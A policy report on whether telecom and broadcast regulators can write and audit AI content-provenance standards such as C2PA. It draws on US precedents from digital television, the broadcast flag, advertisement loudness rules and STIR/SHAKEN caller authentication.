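# Can telecom and media regulators write and audit AI provenance standards?

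## What an AI provenance standard contains and what a regulator must be able to do

An AI provenance standard is a technical specification for recording, marking and detecting where content came from, especially whether an AI system made or changed it. Camera makers, software companies and news organisations began writing these specifications voluntarily, and governments have since made some of this compulsory. The European Union, China and India have all legislated, according to Verfassungsblog's *Synthetic Content Transparency* (2026), and the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can detect it.

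AI provenance laws tend to state an aim and leave the technical details open. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, reviewed 43 US and EU bills and laws from January 2022 to January 2025. Seven had passed, and ten of the 43 told government agencies to develop standards. Someone then has to decide which marks qualify, how well they must work and how to check them. Regulators of telecoms, spectrum and broadcasting are natural candidates, because they have set technical limits on private equipment and networks for decades.

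Whether they can do the same for AI content depends on their legal authority (what statutes let them order) and their technical capacity (the staff, test methods, equipment and access they need to specify, check and update technical rules). A regulator can have legal authority without technical capacity, or the reverse.

The bodies that matter most here differ a good deal:

- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting, telephone networks and radio equipment in the United States.
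- The European Commission, through its AI Office, oversees the EU's code of practice on marking.
- The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for telecoms, energy, post and rail, enforces the EU's AI rules there.
- Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms, spectrum and online safety in the United Kingdom.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China supervises the Chinese internet and issued the country's labelling rules with other ministries.
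- India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, a government department and no independent regulator, writes the rules for online platforms.

### Signed metadata, followed through one image

The most developed provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. According to its founding announcement, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-authentication company Truepic founded it in 2021. The C2PA specification describes metadata that travels with a file and is digitally signed so that later changes can be detected. The public name for this metadata is Content Credentials.

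When an online image generator makes a picture of a flooded street, its software can write statements recording that an AI model made the picture, which model it was, and when. C2PA's specification calls these statements assertions. The software also computes a hash of the picture, which is a short number that a fixed formula derives from data. Changing one pixel changes the hash completely, and nobody can in practice construct a different picture with the same hash. The software includes the hash among the assertions to tie them to this picture.

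Next the software lists the assertions in a single record called the claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the software usually embeds in the image file.

A stranger cannot tell from a public key alone whose key it is. A certificate is a small file in which a certification authority, an organisation that checks signers, attests that the key belongs to a particular signer. The stranger then needs a reason to believe the authority, so C2PA maintains a trust list of the authorities whose certificates count, as its *FAQs* describe. According to its conformance page, C2PA used an interim list in its early years, froze it on 1 January 2026, and is moving signers to an official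 one.

When somebody opens the flood picture in a news app that supports the standard, the app recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It checks the signature with the public key and traces the certificate back to the trust list. If everything matches, the app can show an icon and the words "AI-generated". The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* distinguishes between well-formed, valid and trusted manifests. A manifest can be intact and correctly signed but still not be trusted if the signer's certificate doesn't trace back to an authority on the list.

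The app has established who vouched for the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true. According to C2PA's own explainer, the check covers form, tampering and whether the signer is on a trust list, and passes no judgment on whether the provenance data are "true". Mario Fritz, a computer scientist who reviewed image and video marking for the European Commission, writes in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (2026) that a strong signature may simply seal false information. If the generator's software had written "photograph" where it should have written "AI", the signature would have protected the error. A real photograph can also show a staged flood, even if its manifest is perfect.

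Provenance systems can also fail technically. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nikon camera that signed an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid, a second reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA's answers to common questions call forgery infeasible without breaking current cryptography. That claim can be consistent with the Nikon case, because the paper finds the cryptography sound but the specification's use of it weak. Krawetz also designed a rival signing scheme called SEAL, so a second opinion would be useful, though anyone with the two tools can repeat the comparison.

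The main weakness of signed metadata is that it is stored beside the pixels and can be removed. Many platforms discard metadata on upload to save space or protect privacy, and users can remove it on purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent", so a regulator that finds an unmarked picture has learned very little about its origin. A plain metadata tag with no signature is even easier to add, but anybody can edit it.

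### Watermarks, fingerprints and labels

A watermark puts the signal into the content itself. In Fritz's account, an embedder changes the picture very slightly, during or after generation, and a secret key determines where the changes go. A detector with the same or a related key then looks for that pattern. People cannot see the changes. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can survive compression or a change of format that would remove metadata.

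A watermark detector gives a statistical result. It computes how strongly a picture matches the watermark's pattern and reports a watermark if the match exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more marked pictures but also raises the false positive rate, the share of unmarked pictures that are flagged. A picture offers millions of small choices in which to hide a signal, while a short text with only one correct wording offers almost none. The main weakness of watermarks is that heavy alteration, accidental or deliberate, can destroy the signal. Fritz sees no clear winner among the schemes and thinks the field will probably stay an arms race.

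A second difficulty, which matters more for a regulator than for an engineer, is deciding who gets the detection key. If the company keeps it secret, outsiders cannot check for the mark without the company's help, but if the company shares it widely, people who want to defeat or forge the mark may get it.

Fingerprinting does not alter the content, and the term has two meanings that writers often confuse. In C2PA's usage, a fingerprint is a set of properties that software computes from the content and uses to find the same picture, or a near copy, in a database. A platform could recover the flood picture's lost manifest this way if someone had stored it, but the method finds only content already in the database. Fritz uses the term for passive detection, in which a classifier looks for statistical traces that AI generators leave. This needs no cooperation from anyone, but the classifier is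 less accurate on material from generators or conditions unlike those in its training data, and a false alarm can discredit a genuine recording.

A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption, an icon or a spoken sentence. It is the only one of these devices that informs people directly, but it is weak because someone must choose to show it and anyone who reshares the content must keep it. Labels and machine-readable marks are often used together, since a platform can read the mark and display the label. TikTok has labelled more than three billion items as AI-generated using Content Credentials, watermarks, creator education and labelling tools, according to C2PA (2026).

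### The four tasks of a regulator

A regulator has to state a measurable requirement, choose or write a standard, test compliance, and update the rule. It may be able to do some of these and not others, so "technical capacity" is too vague to assess as a whole.

A measurable requirement is one that two competent laboratories would judge in the same way. Some bills collected by Fábrega and colleagues easily meet that test, such as a Hawaii bill that fixed the font size and position of a disclosure. California's enacted law requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", so far as technically feasible, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation. A laboratory would have to define "extraordinarily difficult" before it could test for it. According to *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), the EU's duty has the same gap because it requires solutions to be effective,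 interoperable, robust and reliable without defining any of these terms operationally. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that the EU code uses "robust" to mean able to perform well under various conditions, but a test would need a list of those conditions.

Fritz shows what such a list might look like for images: compressing the marked picture as a JPEG at quality 75 and again at 50, blurring it, resizing it, cropping it to the central 80 per cent, and measuring the detection rate and the false positive rate again after each step. With invented thresholds, a rule could then require the detector to find 95 of 100 marked images after compression at quality 50 and wrongly flag no more than one in 10,000 unmarked photographs. The rule would also have to specify which photographs or texts to test.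 *Watermarking* (2026) proposes certificates that state the content types, lengths, languages and transformations they cover. According to *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026), neither the EU nor the Chinese rules require anyone to test detection across languages, cultural content types or demographic groups, so a detector that does well on average could do badly in one language without anyone being required to check.

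For the second task, a regulator can write its own specification or make a private one binding by naming it in a rule (incorporation by reference). For signed metadata, C2PA offers an open, royalty-free candidate, but a regulator choosing it should know who steers it. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI joined its steering committee in 2024, as C2PA announced, and TikTok followed in July 2026. Fritz describes the drafting as largely closed to public review. A product must be in C2PA's conformance programme to get a signing certificate. C2PA describes the requirements as stringent, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification rests mostly on companies' own reports, with no examination of source code. Fritz found no common standard for watermarks, so a regulator would have to write one or make each company supply a detector. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) argues that policy should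 push only methods that are ready for use. This is sensible advice, but following it requires someone in the agency who can judge which methods are ready.

Access matters most in testing. Signed metadata is fairly easy to test, because an inspector can collect pictures, run checking software and compare signers with the trust list. Fritz suggests that regulators could sample content in this way. A watermark audit needs the company's detector or its key. If the inspector sends files to the company's web interface instead, the inspector has to trust the company's answer. The EU's marking duty requires no shared test protocol, no independent auditor and no detector outside the vendors' control, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). An inspector should also obtain test output as an ordinary customer would, so that the company cannot prepare special samples. Content with no mark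 calls for passive detectors, whose results justify little more than a closer look. How many samples an audit needs and how often real systems fail are separate empirical questions.

The fourth task has no end date, because new generators appear, provenance signals get easier to remove, and standards change. C2PA published version 2.3 of its specification in January 2026 and version 2.4 in April. A regulator therefore needs staff who stay on after the rule is finished and a legal procedure fast enough to act on what they find.

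| Task | Staff | Access | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a measurable requirement | Signal-processing engineers, statisticians, a lawyer to fix the wording | Companies' test results; marked and unmarked samples | Ordinary computers and a reference collection of content |
| Choose or write a standard | Engineers who can read a cryptographic specification and attend drafting meetings | Drafts, voting rules, licence terms | A trial implementation |
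| Test compliance | Test engineers and auditors | The AI system as customers use it; the detector or its key | Checking software, passive detectors, secure storage for keys |
| Update the rule | A small permanent team | Notice of changes to the standard; complaints and incident reports | The same laboratory, with repeat tests on a schedule |

Few agencies will employ all these people, but they can buy some of the expertise. The European Commission commissioned three outside studies, including Fritz's, covering text, audio, and images with video, and published them together as *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026). Outside expertise helps with the first two tasks but less with the last two, where the agency needs someone available when a company disputes a result.

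### Capture

The companies that build AI systems know most about how to mark their output, so any regulator will depend on them for information, and that dependence can become harmful.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and gets it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. The favours he listed include subsidies, fixed prices and control over the entry of rivals. Control over entry fits provenance rather well. If a law accepted only marks from signers on a private trust list, whoever ran the list would have a say in who could sell AI products. Certification authorities also set their own fees. Stigler's theory is a reason to check whether C2PA uses its list to control entry, though nothing shows that it does.

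Stigler's account makes capture too easy to find, because any rule that companies like will seem to confirm it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) partly in answer to this problem. They call regulation captured only if the industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Anyone diagnosing capture then has to identify the public interest at stake, show that regulation shifted away from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry acted in a way that could plausibly have caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rule still helps but less than it should.

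A regulator might leave cropping out of its robustness test for watermarks because companies told it to. If independent laboratories find that no available watermark survives cropping, the companies' advice was accurate, even if it also suited them. If several marks on the market survive cropping, and the request came from the company whose mark does not, the change looks like capture. Outsiders can look for evidence in the successive drafts, the companies' submissions, and measurements by people the companies do not pay. It also helps to know whether the regulator has ever refused the industry something that mattered. Committee seats and staff who move between agency and company show only that there was an opportunity for capture. If the agency cannot run its own tests, an outsider cannot tell the two cases apart, so a lack of evidence of capture means less where capacity is low.

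### Drift

Drift is a growing gap between a rule's purpose and its effect while the rule's text stays the same. It can happen without anyone intending it. To find it, an observer takes the rule's purpose as it was at adoption, measures the rule's effect then and again later, and asks what changed.

A rule can fall behind the technology it governs. If a law named metadata tags as the approved mark, companies would remain fully compliant even as more and more content lost its tags before reaching readers. US federal agencies run this risk because when they incorporate a private standard by reference, they bind companies to a particular edition, and a later edition has no force until the agency amends its rule. The signs of this problem are an old edition number, steady compliance figures and falling detection rates.

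When a rule instead points to the current version of a private standard, the law changes whenever the standard does. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA removed statements about identified people from its core specification in January 2024 to separate the record of how a file was made from the record of who made it. A law that relied on "the current C2PA specification" to tell the public who made a picture would have lost that content the same month, without any official deciding to remove it. The freezing of the interim trust list raises the same issue, since it changed the terms on which new signers can gain trust. The regulator's own files would not show such changes, so someone at the agency has to read the standards body's version history.

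Enforcement can also drift when an agency keeps a rule but stops checking compliance. Drift can become capture if an agency proposes to update an outdated test and the companies that benefit from the old one repeatedly block the change. Those companies are then responsible for the test staying outdated, and Carpenter and Moss's conditions apply to their blocking just as they would to the writing of a rule.

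## Digital television in the United States: an industry standard, a content mark and a loudness rule

Between 1996 and 2011 the FCC wrote three industry specifications for digital television into binding rules, covering the transmission format, a code in the broadcast that devices had to obey, and the loudness of advertisements. Much of the technical text came from the Advanced Television Systems Committee (ATSC), a standards body that trade associations and engineering societies set up in 1983. An AI provenance rule built on C2PA's specification would follow much the same route, so it matters who did the technical work for television and how much of it the FCC could check.

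### Testing the rival systems

In 1987 the FCC appointed an Advisory Committee on Advanced Television Service to study what should replace analogue television. Its 25 members came from broadcasting, cable, consumer electronics, film and telephone companies. The chairman, Richard Wiley, was a communications lawyer who had run the FCC in the 1970s. In the committee's charter, reprinted in its *Advisory Committee Final Report and Recommendation* (1995), the FCC estimated that the work would take three person-years annually from its own staff and fifteen from outsiders. More than 1,000 people took part over eight years. Members paid the running costs of about $134,000, and the US government gave the committee no money.

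Companies submitted about 23 designs, all analogue. The committee decided early to test only systems that companies had built, and mergers and withdrawals soon reduced the number of competitors. In 1990 General Instrument, an American equipment maker, proposed an all-digital system, and three of its four remaining high-definition rivals switched to digital too. The change delayed the process by at least two years, and the committee had to redesign many of its tests.

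Three laboratories did the testing. Broadcasters and electronics companies built the largest, the Advanced Television Test Center in Virginia, with over $15 million of their own money and $7.5 million in fees from the companies whose systems it tested. CableLabs, the research consortium of American cable operators, ran the cable tests on the same site. The only public laboratory was a Canadian government one in Ottawa, where ordinary viewers from the United States and Canada judged the pictures.

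A television signal degrades on its way to the home, much as a watermarked picture does on its way through a social network. Engineers tested the final prototype by adding random noise, echoes, bursts of interference and signals from neighbouring channels, and measuring how much of each the system could withstand. Fritz's proposed watermark tests work the same way.

In early 1993 a panel of experts spent four days reviewing the test results for the five high-definition systems. It eliminated the last analogue system, from the Japanese broadcaster NHK, and found that all four digital systems needed more work. FCC staff could hardly have learned this from company submissions. The published results were incomplete because the laboratories had also tested an enhanced-definition system, and the committee neither reported nor considered those results, at the request of the system's backers.

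The committee offered the four digital teams a choice between a second, expensive round of tests and a merger. In May 1993 they formed the "Grand Alliance" of AT&T, General Instrument, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Philips, the David Sarnoff Research Center, Thomson and Zenith. The merger probably produced a better design, since the teams could combine the best parts of each system, but it also ended the competition. From then on the committee was helping to shape the only candidate it would judge. Its expert groups negotiated changes for months, and the prototype went through laboratory tests and field tests in Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1995. The committee concluded that the prototype outperformed all four earlier systems, and in November 1995 it recommended the design to the FCC in the form ATSC had documented.

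A consortium made a late proposal to use COFDM, a transmission method that spreads the data over many narrow carriers and that European broadcasters were adopting. The committee's experts decided in August 1995 that the consortium's equipment was not ready for testing and that it had not shown an advantage in most markets. They may well have been right about the hardware of 1995, though ATSC's successor standard uses a method from the COFDM family. When an American broadcaster reopened the question in 1999, FCC engineers reviewed the comparative measurements and recommended keeping the existing method. Their review shows that the FCC could evaluate measurements it had not made.

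The FCC had a narrow role in the original tests. In a memorandum signed with the committee and the laboratories, it agreed to review the test plans, send observers, join the panel of expert viewers, and lend staff and mobile monitoring equipment to the field tests where it could. It kept responsibility for channel planning, which meant deciding where each station could broadcast without interfering with the others. It had also made an important design decision in 1990, when it ruled that high-definition television would be a new system on separate channels rather than an improvement to the analogue signal.

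### The dispute over picture formats

When the FCC chose the committee's members in 1987, it left out computer companies because it did not expect the new television to affect them much. They took part later, but by 1996 many of them opposed the result. Four of ATSC's picture formats used interlaced scanning, which sends the odd and even lines of a picture in turn and so halves the data in each pass. Computer companies wanted only progressive scanning, which sends every line each time. They also disliked the non-square pixels in some formats and argued that the whole package would make receivers more expensive. They proposed one basic 480-line progressive format, with high definition as an optional extra. Two public interest groups, the Consumer Federation of America and the Media Access Project, backed the companies because the groups expected cheaper sets.

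The laboratories had found advantages in both kinds of scanning, and the committee saw no evidence that would justify dropping either. The remaining question was how much the price of a television set should count against the convenience of broadcasters with interlaced cameras and archives. This was a policy question that laboratory tests could not settle, and the FCC did not decide it either. In November 1996 representatives of the broadcasting, computer and receiver industries agreed to support ATSC's standard without its picture formats. The agreement was due to expire on 31 December, according to RF Current, a broadcast engineering newsletter. The FCC adopted the compromise on 24 December.

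The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Television Broadcast Stations; TV Transmission Standards* (1997) summarises the order. The FCC made every part of the ATSC standard compulsory except the picture formats, which it left to the market. It incorporated the standard by reference instead of reprinting it, because the text ran to 194 pages and was easy to obtain. It also declined to set an end date, in part because ATSC had promised to keep reviewing the standard.

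William Schreiber, an MIT engineer who had followed the proceeding from the start, told the FCC that the talks behind the compromise might have broken the federal law on advisory committees. Schreiber (1996), in *The FCC Digital Television Standards Decision*, predicted that leaving the formats open would delay digital television. Schreiber (1998), an article of the same name, added that a private group had met secretly, at the FCC's urging, to settle the dispute. Wiley remembered a more open process. In an interview for TV Tech's *Richard Wiley Recalls The Grand Alliance On Its 25th Anniversary*, he credited peer review, because experts had to defend their views in open meetings. Both men can be right, since Wiley was describing the committee's eight years and Schreiber the bargaining at the end.

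The argument that industry captured the FCC is weak on the questions that laboratories tested. NHK's system lost, no company got its own system adopted whole, and the FCC received evidence that its own three person-years of work could not have produced. The argument is stronger on untested questions such as picture formats. The FCC treated the industries' agreement as support for its view that the rule did not need to include formats, although film-makers objected and a low-power broadcaster complained of having been shut out. Even there, Carpenter and Moss's conditions for capture require a shift away from the public interest, and a compromise that removed a government mandate is poor evidence of such a shift. Full-power stations ended analogue broadcasts in June 2009 and the target had been 2006, but many things besides the formats contributed to the delay.

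For the sound system, the FCC adopted Dolby's technology and rejected a proposal from its rival DTS to leave sound out of the standard, partly because the alternative had not gone through the same extensive testing. That was a fair reason, but relying on it gave whoever organised the tests a large say in who could compete. Schreiber had suggested that later reviews of the standard should go to a small panel with no financial interest in the outcome. The same precaution would make sense for a regulator that relied on C2PA's conformance programme.

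### The broadcast flag

Digital broadcasts are easy to copy without loss. In 2002, film studios and broadcasters told the FCC that the most valuable programmes would move to pay television unless something stopped people from sending them over the internet. In November 2003 the FCC adopted the broadcast flag, the closest American precedent for a mark in content that devices must obey. The D.C. Circuit's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005) clearly describes how it worked.

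The flag was a short code in the data stream that carries a digital programme. ATSC had defined it under the name Redistribution Control Descriptor. Broadcasters could choose whether to use it, as Converge Digest reported at the time. The programme was not encrypted and older receivers would ignore the code, so the scheme depended on new devices. Any product made on or after 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts, including a computer with a tuner, had to recognise the flag. A device that found the flag could pass the programme on only through outputs and recording methods with approved protection.

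The mark was a plain metadata tag with no signature, the weakest kind of provenance mark. The FCC compensated by regulating the equipment that read it. It required the protection to withstand an ordinary user with generally available tools. That standard is lower than resistance to experts, but a test engineer could apply it more easily than California's "extraordinarily difficult to remove".

The FCC approved protection technologies under an interim procedure. A company certified that its technology was suitable, others could object, and the Commission decided from the written submissions. In August 2004 it approved 13 technologies, including a system from TiVo, a maker of video recorders, that let customers send recordings to their other devices. The film studios and the National Football League had opposed the TiVo system. Unlike in the laboratory programme of the 1990s, the FCC judged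 the security of competing products largely on statements from their makers and their makers' rivals.

Nine library and consumer organisations sued. To show that the rule would harm somebody, they cited a librarian at North Carolina State University whose library helped a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language programme online for distance learners. The flag would probably have prevented this. The organisations also argued that the rule conflicted with copyright law and was badly reasoned, but the court decided the case on their argument that the FCC had no power to make the rule.

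The FCC had relied on its "ancillary" jurisdiction rather than on a specific grant of power from Congress. This jurisdiction lets it make rules that support its other duties, but only if the subject falls within its general authority over communication by wire and radio and the rule is reasonably ancillary to a responsibility that Congress gave it. The court held that the FCC failed the first condition because its authority covers a television set while the set is receiving a broadcast, and the flag had no effect until the broadcast was over. The judges wrote that the rules were "ancillary to nothing". The FCC had never claimed such power over equipment in seven decades, and it had previously told Congress that it did not have that power.

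The court struck the rule down on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply. Kathleen Abernathy, an FCC commissioner, had voted for the flag in 2003 despite doubting the agency's jurisdiction, and had hoped for a ruling before the start date. The flag shows that a regulator can have a finished specification and a working approval procedure but lack the legal authority to impose the rule. Like the flag, an FCC rule ordering phones or apps to display a provenance mark would act after transmission, so it would need a firmer statutory basis than the flag had.

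The flag is also easier to describe as capture than the 1996 standard. *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commissions*, the challengers' summary of argument published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the FCC bowed to copyright holders led by the film studios and issued a rule those companies had drafted. Mondaq's *Court Refuses to Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag* also traces the scheme largely to a private technical group. The main evidence for the flag was a prediction, so the usual defense that industry supplied evidence the regulator could not have produced does not help much. The FCC conceded that the threat of mass copying was "not imminent". Two commissioners objected in part because nothing stopped broadcasters from flagging material already in the public domain. However, the FCC approved TiVo's system over the studios'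 objections, which a fully captured agency would have been unlikely to do.

### ATSC 3.0 and private encryption

Broadcasters later used contracts to obtain much of what the FCC could not order. In 2017 the FCC allowed stations to adopt ATSC 3.0, a new standard that existing television sets could not receive. Trusty (2025) recalled in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* that the agency was responding to an industry coalition's proposal. Adoption was voluntary, and stations that switched generally also had to keep broadcasting in the old format, ATSC 1.0.

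Stations using ATSC 3.0 can encrypt their signal. A private body, the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), manages the certificates and keys, and a device without its approval cannot show an encrypted channel. This is much stronger than the flag, which an old receiver could ignore. It also gives A3SA the control over entry that Stigler warned about. C2PA's trust list is a weaker control, because a picture from an untrusted signer still opens.

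Thousands of viewers, many of them early buyers of the new equipment, complained to the FCC. The agency's *Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), adopted that October, proposed no rule on encryption but asked for comments. According to TV Tech's *FCC Plots a Murky Roadmap for the NextGen TV Transition*, the agency asked what encryption costs manufacturers, whether it keeps them out of the market, and whether keys are available on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Lon.TV's *The FCC Vote on ATSC 3.0 Opens a New Comment Period*, by a campaigner against the encryption, reported that the FCC also asked whether it should regulate encryption itself instead of leaving this to A3SA. Earlier that year, EFF (2025) and others had argued that A3SA's certification suppresses competition, and that the FCC would exceed its powers under the 2005 judgment if it granted a broadcasters'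 petition for a compulsory switch.

In 2026 the dispute moved to emergency alerts. Weigel, a broadcaster, told the FCC that ATSC 3.0 threatened them. A3SA replied that the problems came from how two devices had implemented the encryption (Winslow, 2026, *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS*). A regulator could settle this factual disagreement by testing a range of receivers. SiliconDust, which makes receivers, asked stations to switch off encryption for a nationwide test of the alert system (Kurz, 2026, *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*). SiliconDust said that three services did so and most did not (Radio & Television Business Report, 2026, *Silicondust*).

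The FCC has not given broadcasters everything they want. Many of them lobbied for a compulsory date to finish the switch, but the agency's draft did not set one, according to *FCC Tees Up Next Gen TV Transition for October Open Meeting* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The FCC instead proposed to end the duty to broadcast in both formats and let each station choose. The industry is also divided. Weigel, whose business depends on carrying many channels in the old format, opposes a forced switch, according to *Weigel To FCC* (Jacobson, 2026).

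Edward Czarnecki, an ATSC board member who filed as an individual, used game theory to argue that an indefinite transition is the policy least able to solve the coordination problem, in which stations, manufacturers and viewers may each wait for the others to move (Winslow, 2026, *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies*). Broadcasters made a similar point in 1996. At a conference on 2 December 2026, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that the agency was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0 and that 5G broadcasting, doing nothing and a spectrum auction were also possible. Broadcasters at the same conference were still asking for final rules and an end date for ATSC 1.0 (Tayloe and Daneman, 2026, *Carr*).

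ATSC also has watermark standards that could carry provenance. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media*, by Simmons and Winograd of Verance, which sells watermarking technology, proposed combining them with C2PA's signed metadata. In their example, a viewer records a 20-second clip from a news broadcast and posts it online. The recording loses any attached metadata, but a watermark can still carry a web address and a time code. A platform could use these to fetch the broadcaster's signed manifest and an authentic copy of the same passage. Because an open watermark can be altered or copied, the platform would trust only the signature on what it fetched. If a forger moved a genuine watermark onto a faked clip, the clip would not match the manifest, and the platform could show the real one beside it. The scheme works only if platforms choose to look for the watermark.

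### Loud advertisements and automatic updating

Viewers had complained about loud advertisements for decades. In 1984 the FCC gave up an attempt to regulate them because perceived loudness seemed too subjective. By 2009 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, had standardised a usable measure, a formula that filters sound roughly as the ear does and averages its energy. Much of the research behind it came from the Communications Research Centre in Ottawa, which also managed the laboratory where viewers had judged the rival television systems. ATSC built the formula into a recommended practice called A/85.

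Digital broadcasts carry a number for the loudness of a programme's speech, which the receiver uses to adjust the volume. Under A/85, a station measures the loudness of each advertisement and makes sure it matches this number. If the number represents −24 on the loudness scale, an advertisement measuring −18 is too loud, and the station has to turn it down or correct the number. Two competent laboratories measuring the same advertisement would get nearly the same result.

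The Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act of 2010 required the FCC to make A/85 compulsory for advertisements on broadcast, cable and satellite television. The FCC issued its rule in 2011, and it took effect in December 2012. Congress left the agency almost no choice about the technical content, because the rule had to incorporate ATSC's document and "any successor" that ATSC approved.

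This clause removes the argument over whether to adopt a new edition, so the rule does not stay tied to an old one the way the 1997 television rule did. The clause soon proved useful because the original formula averaged an entire advertisement, so a few seconds of silence could offset a very loud passage. In 2013 ATSC revised A/85 to exclude the quietest parts from the average, and the FCC adopted the revision in 2014.

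In practice, the update was not automatic. Federal publication rules allow only a specific edition to be incorporated, so the FCC still had to issue an order, and it gave companies until June 2015 to comply. The revision became binding more than two years after ATSC made it. That would be slow for AI watermarks, which researchers may learn to strip within months.

The successor clause weakens the FCC's control over the rule. If ATSC had loosened the limit, the FCC would have had no clear power to refuse the change, and only Congress could have altered the arrangement. The companies that the rule binds are well represented in the body that writes it. Lawyers also dispute how far Congress may hand rulemaking to private organisations. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running the FCC's fund for universal telephone service because the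 FCC kept the final say. The successor clause leaves the FCC with much less say. Congress limited the risk by confining the clause to one document and to advertisements. A provenance law that adopted "any successor" to C2PA's whole specification would give up far more control, because that specification also determines who can be trusted and what a manifest discloses.

The only revision so far that mattered to viewers closed a loophole to the industry's disadvantage, so the clause shows no sign of capture. There is more reason to doubt enforcement. Under the statute, a company complies if it installs, uses and maintains the right equipment in a commercially reasonable manner. The FCC does not monitor loudness and waits for complaints to show a pattern. A/85 measures average loudness, so an advertisement can meet the standard and still startle someone who has just watched a quiet scene.

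In February 2025, after a rise in complaints, the FCC asked the public whether its loudness rules still worked. The federal rule cited the current edition of the technical standard, but the CALM Act does not cover streaming services, where a growing share of the audience watches television. California passed its own law in October 2025 to extend the loudness limit to them.

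## Caller ID authentication: signed metadata for telephone calls

Since June 2021 the FCC has required telephone companies to attach signed provenance data to calls. The data cover the caller's number, not the content of the call, but the method is similar to C2PA's. The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of technical documents it is based on. It is the closest working precedent for compulsory signed metadata, and it has run long enough to produce results.

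Congress ordered the system because of spoofing. Caller ID displays whatever number the calling side supplies, so a fraudster can make a call appear to come from the victim's bank. Spoofing helps people who make illegal robocalls (automated or prerecorded calls) gain trust and avoid being traced. Some spoofing is lawful, such as when a company shows its main number on calls from an outgoing-only line. The system therefore has to establish whether a caller may use a number, which is harder than identifying the line the call came from.

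### One call from start to finish

Suppose a dentist's office in Ohio calls a patient in Texas. On a network that uses internet technology, the office's carrier starts the call by sending a set-up message that includes the number the patient will see. The carrier also creates a token, a small block of data containing the two numbers, the time and a letter from A to C. It signs the token with its private key and adds it to the set-up message, along with the web address of its certificate. Any other carriers that handle the call on the way should pass the token along. The patient's carrier fetches the certificate, confirms that an approved authority issued it and checks the signature on the token. It can then feed the result into the software that blocks suspicious calls or labels them as spam.

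The letter is the carrier's attestation, its statement of how much it knows about the caller. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice proposing changes to the system, gives the criteria:

- A means that the carrier put the call onto the network, knows its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- B means that the carrier put the call onto the network and knows its customer, but has not verified the link to the number.
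- C means that the carrier cannot say either of those things about the caller, typically because the call came in from abroad.

A call with a B or a C may be honest. If the dentist got the number from one carrier and places calls through another, the second carrier cannot see who holds the number, and the call would normally get a B. Carriers that sell service to resellers have a similar problem, because they know the reseller but not the reseller's customers.

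As with a C2PA manifest, a valid signature does not make the signed statement true, and the carrier may have checked nothing before choosing the attestation level. The technical standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, and relies on carriers to be careful because they want to protect their reputations. Two competent laboratories could disagree about whether a carrier meets such a requirement.

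### Who wrote the rules

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, designed the token and its signature. The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a standards body for the telephone industry, wrote the SHAKEN documents with the SIP Forum, an industry association. These documents tell carriers how to use those protocols. ATIS publishes the three standards that the FCC made compulsory, one on signing and two on governance.

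The industry also set up the governing body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), in 2018, following a plan from a working group on call authentication. STI-GA operates under ATIS, sets the conditions for taking part and appoints an administrator, currently the company iconectiv. A carrier that wants to sign calls first obtains a credential from iconectiv, then presents it to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, so the carrier needs a valid credential each time it renews. In its report on 2025, STI-GA defends the industry's control partly on the ground that industry can react quickly and change course (STI-GA, 2026).

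In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress directed the FCC to require STIR/SHAKEN on internet-based telephone networks by 30 June 2021. This gave the FCC the specific authority it had lacked for the broadcast flag. Congress also told the FCC to review the system's effectiveness every three years and allowed it to extend the deadline for carriers that would suffer undue hardship.

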